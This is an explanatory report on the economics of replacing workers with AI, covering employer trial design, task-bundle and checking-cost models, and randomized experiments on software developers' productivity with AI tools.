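### What these trials add, and where they can mislead

A benchmark score covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Epoch AI's trial also covered requirements that its staff share but don't write into each brief, such as how much to put in a chart. The models had to find relevant material in a workspace, as a new employee would. The people judging the work had a reason to notice a misleading result, because Epoch AI would have to publish it or base its next study on it.

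This trial is realistic, but its result may not apply to any other employer. Epoch AI is a small research organization with demanding standards, and Mantell and Stewart quote its researchers as saying that AI cannot yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch." A firm that mostly needs the basic charts Epoch AI has begun to automate would get a very different result. The trial also has only eleven tasks. Each one makes up about nine percentage points of an equally weighted average, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can change a model's score noticeably.

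Judges who know that a machine did the work may grade it more strictly or more leniently, and employees grading a system that could replace them have a stake in the result. The setup can also distort a trial, because a model given one attempt in an unfamiliar workspace may do worse than it would after a week of adjustments to its instructions and tools, as the second phase of Project Vend suggests. A failed trial is therefore better evidence about that setup than about what the model could do.

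### A trial to run before replacing a role

An employer can avoid many of these problems without a research team. The steps below assume that the employer keeps its current staff until the trial is over.

1. **List the role's real tasks and draw a sample.** Calendars, support tickets and sent email are better sources than a job description. The sample should be random within each type of task and should include unclear requests. Upwork's test covered only fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope and a single milestone, so its results say little about the rest of a freelancer's work.

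2. **Write the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the output.** The people who use the work should decide which criteria are critical, and a task should pass only if it meets all of those. Employees should do some of the same tasks under the same criteria, because they will fail some too.

3. **Hide who did the work.** Someone outside the review should remove names and obvious signs of AI writing, then mix the AI's work with the employees'. A second reviewer should grade part of the sample independently. If the two often disagree, small differences between the AI and the staff mean nothing.

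4. **Record every hour that people spend.** This includes writing instructions, checking work that turns out to be good, and redoing work that doesn't.

5. **Run the trial long enough to meet rare cases.** If a serious error occurs in one task out of 100, a trial of 60 tasks has a better than even chance of missing it. About 300 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some cases depend on the calendar, so a trial on a firm's accounts that ends in November would miss the year-end closing.

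6. **Repeat the trial when the model changes.** Ho's agents failed everything in February 2026, and by October Epoch AI had handed part of its chart-making to AI. A negative result can be out of date within months. A positive one needs rechecking too, because a new version may fail in ways that the reviewers have not learned to spot.

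## Why doing the tasks is not the same as doing the job

An AI system that passes an employer's trial has shown it can do the tasks in the sample, but employers hire people to do whole jobs. Economists connect the two by treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking which tasks a machine can take over, what happens to the others, and how many people the employer still needs. Much of the answer is simple arithmetic, and some of that arithmetic supports replacing staff.

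### A job as a bundle of tasks

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and keeps up with research. A system that read X-rays perfectly would do only one of these tasks. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That work predates ChatGPT, so the result might be different today.

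Employment can rise or fall when a machine takes over a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Automation can also make a product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the employer needs more people for the remaining tasks.

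It also matters which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that both looked doomed 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the harder problems. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39%, while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their work, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13%, but their employment rose by 175%. Many other things changed over those decades, but across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that wages tended to rise where the remaining tasks required more expertise and fall where they required less.

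### Amdahl's law

In computing, Amdahl's law describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a software engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If AI makes coding three times faster, those 12 hours become four. The other 28 hours stay the same, so the week's work now takes 32 hours. Tripling her coding speed therefore lets the engineer get 25% more done per hour.

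If a task takes up a share s of working time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times as fast. For example, if coding takes up 30% of the time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job is 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only 1.43 times as fast.

A team of ten such engineers would save two people's worth of time, so their manager would face the same questions as the finance director who hoped to cut ten accountants. If faster coding also meant each engineer spent four more hours a week reviewing other people's code, half the saving would disappear.

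Amdahl's law limits how much AI can raise productivity, but that limit protects jobs less as AI takes on more of the work. If AI can speed up 30% of an engineer's week, the engineer can become at most 1.43 times as productive, but at 90% the limit is ten times.

*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) presents a similar calculation for the whole economy by the economists Jones and Tonetti. Software accounts for about 2% of economic output, and even if AI made software work infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2%, assuming that extra software is a poor substitute for food, housing and everything else. The calculation covers only software.

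### What checking costs

Amdahl's law leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. The earlier calculations for an engineer with a coding agent and a designer with ten projects included it, and both follow the same formula. Let h be the hours a person needs to do a task, p the probability that the AI's version is good enough, and c the hours it takes to check that version. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, delegating takes c + (1 − p) × h hours on average, so it saves time only if c < p × h.

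For a seven-hour task, the result depends heavily on both p and c:

| Chance of success (p) | Hours to check (c) | Average hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 3 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3 | 7.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the AI does the task correctly four times out of ten and still wastes the person's time.

Patwardhan and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate savings on GDPval. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts. After including the time an expert would spend checking and redoing work, the speedup fell to 1.12 times with one attempt per task and 1.39 times if the expert let the model keep trying. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5% of tasks, an expert who tried the model once would have been slower than one who worked without it.

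Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that the time needed to review GPT-5's work would limit the speedup to 3.6-fold, even if the model never made a mistake. That implies about two hours of checking on a seven-hour task. Later models come much closer to the limit. With GPT-5.5, whose win-or-tie rate is 84.9%, the same two hours of checking would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast.

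These figures omit the time many employers spend checking a human expert's work, which biases them against the AI, but they also omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which favors it.

### Errors that the checker misses

The formula assumes that the checker finds every failure. If she misses a share m of them, and each one she misses takes d hours to fix later, delegating saves time only if c < p × h − (1 − p) × m × (d − h).

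In the table's best case, the AI fails on 30% of tasks. If the checker misses one failure in ten, 3% of the finished work contains an error. Delegating is still worthwhile unless the average missed error does damage equivalent to more than 137 hours of work, assuming that people make no errors when they work alone. If the checker misses half of the failures, the limit drops to 33 hours. A wrong color on a slide does far less damage than that, but a wrong figure in a tax return could do much more.

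Lijo calls this limit the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. An employer can estimate both in a trial. When a study measures only speed, people who check less look more productive. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. These consultants finished faster than those without AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

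People may also check too little because they trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When the reviewer's estimate of the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when its estimate was correct. The experiment used a single AI model as the reviewer, so people might behave differently.

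### Errors that add up along a chain

The tasks in a job are usually linked, so a mistake in one can spoil the next. If a piece of work has 20 steps and an AI system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 20 right is only about 36% (0.95²⁰).

A common argument against replacing people with AI agents is that small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong would complete a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time. This assumes that nobody catches an error along the way. If the agent noticed and fixed four out of five of its mistakes, its error rate per step would fall to 1%, and it would complete all 20 steps correctly about 82% of the time.

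Agents can correct their own mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again. METR estimates that the best models complete half of the tasks that take a person about a week. If such a task had 200 steps and the agent could never recover from a mistake, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time to succeed on half of its attempts. It seems more likely that agents make mistakes and repair many of them. The Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer, which also suggests that errors do not simply accumulate.

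The quality of the repairs depends on what the agent can check its work against. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its documents before submitting them, it looked at them as images in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. A test or an original data file gives an agent independent evidence that something is wrong, but an agent that has misunderstood the client's request will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its own work.

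An employer can also have the agent try again. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that does several steps in a row and repeats the whole chain until a person, who checks only the last step, accepts the result. With a 36% success rate, that takes 2.8 attempts on average. If each check takes an hour, the person spends on average less than three hours on work that might have taken her days. This works only for mistakes that the employer can undo, and starting over doesn't undo a payment to the wrong supplier.

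### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

The failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the seal's name for his theory of production, in which one badly done step can ruin the product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies his idea to jobs. In its model, the value of a worker's output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

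*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economics blog aleximas, works through a version of the model in which quality rises in proportion to the time spent. Suppose a job has four equally important tasks, and a worker spends ten hours a week on each. If we call the quality of each task 1, her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over two tasks at the same quality, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two and double their quality, so her output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

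Her output would rise even if the AI did its two tasks somewhat worse than she had. If the AI's quality were 0.6, her output would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44. It would fall only if the AI's quality were below 0.5.

An average of task scores would miss all this. Many studies of how "exposed" a job is to AI add up the tasks that AI could do, and they would rate the job in this example as 50% exposed. A manager might conclude that half the staff could go, although each remaining worker has become more valuable. An average can also make AI look too good. A system that did three of the four tasks perfectly but could not do the fourth would average 75%, yet its output would be zero without a person to do the fourth.

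The result depends on extra time improving the work. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents may use the time to prepare a better strategy. But a payroll clerk with twice as long to enter the same figures will not produce a payroll twice as good. When more time no longer improves the work, the employer has spare hours and a reason to cut staff.

When workers become more productive, employers may need fewer of them. In an example on the aleximas blog, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. Nine of them lose their jobs if customers want no more calculators at the lower price, but the firm hires if customers buy many more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans replies that this happens only under certain conditions, and that lawyers, for example,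 might just have less work.

### Why an employer might replace the worker anyway

Comparing AI with today's jobs assumes that the jobs stay as they are. Demirer and colleagues show how much an employer can gain by reorganizing them. In one of their examples, a piece of work has three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 hours. The AI succeeds on them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Checking its work on the first step would take as long as doing the step, and the AI usually fails at the second. An employer who decided each step separately would have a person do the first two and give only the third to the AI, for a total of 35.4 hours.

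It takes less human time to let the AI do all three steps and check only the end result, which takes four hours. The AI succeeds about 26% of the time, so it needs about four attempts, but the total is still 15.6 hours of human time. The employer has cut the human work by more than half, even though a person was the better choice for two of the three steps.

The saving disappears if the final check cannot reveal a mistake in an earlier step. A polished report may contain data that the AI took from the wrong table, just as faulty scripts passed the APEX-SWE tests. Still, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI tend to come in consecutive blocks, as their model predicts.

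Employers can also change who does the remaining work. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a firm may keep a senior job and eliminate the junior one that used to include the automated task. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower pay for beginners in software, because it does the basic programming that made them useful, but they think employment could grow as people with less technical skill enter the field. On either view, a senior engineer may gain from a tool that makes a junior one easier to replace.

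An employer may also accept work that is cheaper and slightly worse. GPT-5 lost to the professionals on about 61% of the GDPval tasks, but when other experts looked at a sample of the losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar" and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. For an employer who needed only usable work, GPT-5 would have succeeded on roughly 82% of tasks instead of 39%. However, the experts rated about 3% of the losing work, or nearly 2% of all tasks, catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. That rate might be too high for a hospital.

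Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "so-so" technologies threaten jobs more than brilliant ones do. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can still replace the person in some tasks, but it saves too little money to create much demand for other work. An employer can therefore have a sound financial reason to replace people with a system that is not as good as they are, so the replacement does not prove that the system matches them.

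Checking may also get easier. In the table, an AI with a 40% success rate goes from wasting time to saving 1.8 hours when the checking time falls from three hours to one. An employer could make checking easier by asking for links to the source of every figure, or by writing automatic tests. Lijo's model suggests that easier checking also reduces the errors that get through, while a more accurate AI mostly saves time, because people respond by checking less.

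Checking the AI's drafts stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI makes errors in more than about 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that level, an employer would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. A large company could do that in a week for a common type of document, but a small firm might never produce enough drafts.

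The O-ring argument also no longer applies once AI can do every task in the job. The aleximas blog points out that an employer has little reason to spend $10 million automating one task if a worker still has to do 19 others. If that task is the last one left, the same investment saves the whole salary. A worker's value could therefore rise for years as AI takes over parts of the job, and then fall suddenly. Jobs with few tasks are at greater risk, which is why the blog considers long-haul truck drivers more vulnerable than management consultants, although AI can already do more of a consultant's work.

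According to Autor, if no such bottlenecks remained anywhere in the economy, people could still work, but an hour of their labor would be worth only as much as the computing power needed to replace it.

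## Experiments that measure developers with and without AI

Prompting an AI system, waiting for it and checking its work all take time, so it is hard to tell just by watching whether a person gains by using one. Researchers can find out with a randomized experiment, which randomly assigns who gets the AI or which tasks allow it. If there are enough people and tasks, a difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. Researchers have run several such experiments with software developers since 2022. In one, developers finished in less than half the time with AI, and in another they took about a fifth longer with it.

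### METR's 2025 experiment

METR found the slowdown in a study between February and June 2025, in which it paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict rules about what contributors could add.

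Each developer listed work that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, sent the finished work through the project's normal review, and logged how long the task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

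The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been tiny or severe.

Staffing depends on output per hour, which doesn't change by the same percentage as time per task. If time per task changes by a share S, output per hour is multiplied by 1 / (1 + S). If tasks take 19% longer, output per hour falls by about 16%, since 1 / 1.19 is about 0.84.

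Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already fix more than 60% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. An employer who expected from that score that the model would speed up these developers would have been wrong, because it slowed them down. The developers had to satisfy reviewers as well as pass automated tests, which probably explains part of the difference between the benchmark and the experiment.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

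Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts money for accurate predictions. The economics experts expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine learning experts 38%.

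The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later logged, whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to judge because they did each task only once and had to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

People can also underestimate the benefit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Participants who used Copilot guessed a gain of 35%, when it had cut their time by 55.8%. Those who worked without it had only watched a one-minute video about it, and they also guessed 35% on average. In both experiments, people's estimates after using AI were close to the expectations of people who had not yet used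 it for the work. Such estimates may therefore reflect a tool's reputation more than its effect.

Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon may have saved days of work, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. When METR looked at seven people who had reported gains in value of ten times or more, it could see public work from only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 experiment.

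Subtracting the 39 points by which developers overestimated their speedup in 2025 would not correct these answers, because developers in the Copilot study underestimated theirs, and tools improved greatly in between. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. An employer who asks its developers how much faster AI makes them will learn how they feel about the tool, but will need timed work to measure its effect on their speed.

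### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five of them:

- The developers expected too much from AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
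- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

Under these conditions, checking the AI's work takes more time than the AI saves, because the person would have been quick alone and the AI is often wrong. The screen recordings are consistent with this explanation. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

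The evidence for another nine explanations was mixed or missing. One is that the developers lacked practice with AI, which is plausible because only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but they slowed down no more than the others. Some found working with AI less tiring and may have accepted a slower pace in return. Becker and colleagues also could not rule out that the tasks were unusually short, that AI led developers to do more than the tasks required, that the order of the tasks mattered, or that first drafts written with AI were worse. Waiting for AI output took up only 4% of developers' time. Better prompting or more computing per request might have helped, but nobody tested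 this.

The evidence counted against the remaining six possible explanations for the slowdown. Most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and they still slowed down by 24%. Reviewers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Abandoned tasks, the choice of time measure, the statistical method and outdated models did not seem to explain the result either.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into small groups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions. They also warn against applying the result to other settings and say it is consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

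### The follow-up that METR does not trust

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, after many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs with little help. In its February update, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data do not rule out that AI made no difference. METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the negative sign means that tasks took less time.

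Taking 18% less time means doing about 22% more work per hour, and taking 4% less time means doing about 4% more. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects to claims that the update proved an 18% productivity boost. The objection is sound, because METR itself considers the data too unreliable to show how large the gain is.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because random assignment would have made them do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

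If developers keep some tasks out of an experiment, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Overall, AI saves 20%. If she withholds those two because she would hate to do them by hand, the experiment measures a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and then could not say how long each task had taken. For example, a developer who runs two agents side by side for three hours and logs three hours for each task has recorded six hours instead of three. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the group without AI.

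METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the true gain is likely larger than its estimates. It adds that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

This conclusion assumes that AI would have helped most on the missing tasks. That depends on the developers' expectations, which had been badly wrong in the first experiment, but a reanalysis of METR's data offers some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% over all tasks, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help. If half of the tasks were missing and those resembled the most favorable part of the data, the saving would be about 20%. This is a rough guess at how much selection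 could matter, because TFD chose assumptions that lean toward a large gain and did not calculate the uncertainty.

The first experiment probably had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore somewhat overstate the slowdown. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also does not cleanly measure progress, because the two experiments differed in developers, tasks, pay and amount of selection, as well as in tools.

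### Experiments with earlier tools

Peng and colleagues ran the first widely cited experiment in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, paid more to those who finished sooner, and randomly chose who could use Copilot. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for the others, or 55.8% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished.

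The task was a small exercise, and similar code probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The result shows that AI could greatly speed up one kind of programming in 2022, but programmers rarely write a simple web server from scratch at work.

Google tested its own tools on a more realistic task in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a message-logging service to unfamiliar code in ten files. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114. After accounting for factors such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%. The uncertainty ranged from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase,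 so the adjusted result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The largest experiments took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed data from 4,867 developers whose companies gave them access to Copilot at random or in a random order in 2022 and 2023. The developers did their ordinary work, and the researchers counted the pull requests each completed per week. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between 6% and 46%.

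The 26% increase in output applies to developers who started using Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and at all three companies 30% to 40% never tried it. In the first months at Microsoft and Accenture, the estimated effect of offering Copilot, averaged over users and non-users, was about 5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 26% therefore overstates the gain a manager could expect from buying licenses for everyone.

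Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues left it out of their main estimate because the data were poor. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

| Experiment | AI tools | Work | Measured result | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot suggestions | One small new program | 55.8% less time | About 126% more |
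| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Copilot suggestions | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests a week | 26% more, if hours stayed the same |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google's internal tools | One set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | About 27% more |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Developers' own tasks in familiar code | 19% more time | About 16% less |
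| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Agents and other tools | Developers' own tasks | 18% less time | About 22% more |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Agents and other tools | Developers' own tasks | 4% less time | About 4% more |

### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason that METR's results differ from those of the first experiments is how well the developers knew the code. The freelancers were starting a new program and Google's engineers were reading code they had never seen, so AI could save them a lot of searching. METR's developers already knew where everything was. But familiarity may not explain the whole difference. In METR's second experiment, the new recruits came from more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones where AI should have helped more, yet they appeared to gain less than the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much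 that this could be chance, and the most enthusiastic users of AI may not have signed up.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI helps less experienced developers more. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, while longer-serving colleagues gained 8% to 13%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a trial at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants took part. They finished short Python exercises 42% faster with Copilot, and those least skilled in Python benefited most. At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain more, but that result was far from statistically significant (p = 0.706).

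Larger gains for junior developers would show that they get more done with AI than without it, not that AI can replace them.

A company could describe a single experiment as a success or a failure, depending on which measure it chose to report. In a trial at Accenture, Copilot users completed 18% more pull requests, made 4% fewer individual changes to the code and compiled it 92% more often. Of these three differences, only the increase in compiling was statistically significant. The share of successful builds fell by 17%, so some of the extra compiling may have been trial and error.

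METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. If it had counted code, AI would have looked productive, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use it. Their tasks also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked but finished fewer tasks per hour. Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used five. They conclude that the tools can support productivity but that the evidence does not yet allow simple conclusions that hold in every setting.

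Counting pull requests is a reasonable way to measure output when teams keep the same habits, which is the defense Cui and colleagues give. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, so the extra ones do not seem to have been worse. The measure is riskier with agents, which can produce many small changes with little effort.

### The disappearing control group

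No known randomized study measures developers using the AI agents of late 2026. The newest studies of such agents in companies, including *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers Microsoft developers, compare people who chose to use them with people who did not.

An experiment on current agents would be difficult to run because researchers need people who are willing to work without AI. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, when developers in the control group asked for the tool. METR lost participants and tasks in 2025 because developers didn't want to work without AI. It is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from withholding individual tasks but would make it even harder to recruit people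 who like AI. METR also expects experiments to become more expensive as work without AI takes longer compared with work that uses it.

The closest randomized study from 2026, *(Im)Paired Programming*, avoided the problem by giving both groups some AI. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025.

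Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had started with the agent did slightly better because their first versions were more complete. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, they did worse. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted every edit automatically understood the least. Most students still preferred the agent.

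With the agent, weaker students produced code as accurate as stronger students did, but the stronger students still understood it better. An employer who plans to keep a few people to supervise agents therefore would not be able to tell from finished code which of them could spot a mistake in it. The study covered students doing one exercise that took about an afternoon, so professionals who work on a system for months might learn it better.

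Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend, and found no evidence that it is. In late 2024, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each finished version to a new developer, who had to extend it without AI. The two stages involved 151 people, nearly all of them professionals. The new developers took about the same time with both kinds of code, and there was no significant difference in the quality of their results. In the first stage, people with AI finished about 31% sooner, but AI use was not randomly assigned. The experiment took place before coding agents were common, so it provides little evidence about programs that an agent writes almost entirely.

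### Assistance tested, substitution untested

All of these experiments compare a developer who has AI with one who has no AI or a weaker tool. In METR's experiments, the developer chose the task, decided whether to use the AI's code and answered the reviewers. A 22% gain in output shows that the developer worked faster, but not what the agent would have produced without the developer.

The 2025 slowdown also does not show that AI was unable to replace anyone, because a developer may lose time by closely supervising an agent on a task it could mostly have done alone. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that, in some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help. But the agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so somebody would still have had to finish the work.

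A speedup can still justify a smaller team if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose that tasks like those in METR's second experiment fill half of each developer's week. Saving 18% of the time spent on them would free 9% of the week, which in a team of ten adds up to a little less than one person's time. With the 4% saving measured for new recruits, the team would free a fifth of one person's time. Agents have improved since then, and METR thinks both figures were too low even at the time, so a manager would need current measurements from the team itself.

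An employer could test directly whether an AI agent can replace a developer by randomly assigning each of its own tasks to either an agent working alone or a developer. The developer could use AI, as most developers now do, so nobody would have to give it up for the experiment.

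## What company records and code repositories show

Experiments on coding agents have become hard to run because few developers will give the agents up. Researchers can instead use existing records to study how output changed after people started using AI. GitHub records the date and author of every change to a project, and companies log when each employee first uses a tool. These studies cover far more developers than the experiments did, but the tools weren't assigned at random, so researchers have to estimate what output would have been without them.

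### How to compare adopters with everyone else

Most of these studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a project merged 20 pull requests per month before its developers adopted an agent and 30 per month afterward, while a similar project that never adopted one went from 20 to 24. The first project merged ten more per month, but four of those would probably have come anyway. The estimated effect of the agent is therefore six per month, or 25% more than the expected 24. The estimate is right only if the two projects would have grown equally without the agent.

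Projects that invest in AI often differ from others before they do so. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) covers 509 open-source projects that used coding agents. In 273 of them, developers had saved instructions for AI in the project. These projects were about as old as the other 236, but even before adopting agents they had far more stars (which GitHub users give to projects they like) and more pull requests. Anyone who compared the two groups only after adoption might credit the instructions for activity that was already there.

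Researchers reduce this problem by estimating each project's probability of adopting AI from its earlier characteristics, then comparing adopters with non-adopters that had a similar probability. This matching can't correct for factors that aren't recorded. For example, a programmer who has just left a job to work full time on a project may start using an AI agent the same week, and the project would have sped up without it.

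Non-adopters can also be hard to identify. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates adoption from the first pull request with a visible trace of an agent, such as a branch name that starts with "cursor/" or "claude/". Developers who paste in code from a chatbot leave no such trace. Some projects in a comparison group therefore probably use AI too, which makes the tools look less effective than they are.

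### Cursor projects, Cursor companies and Google's survey

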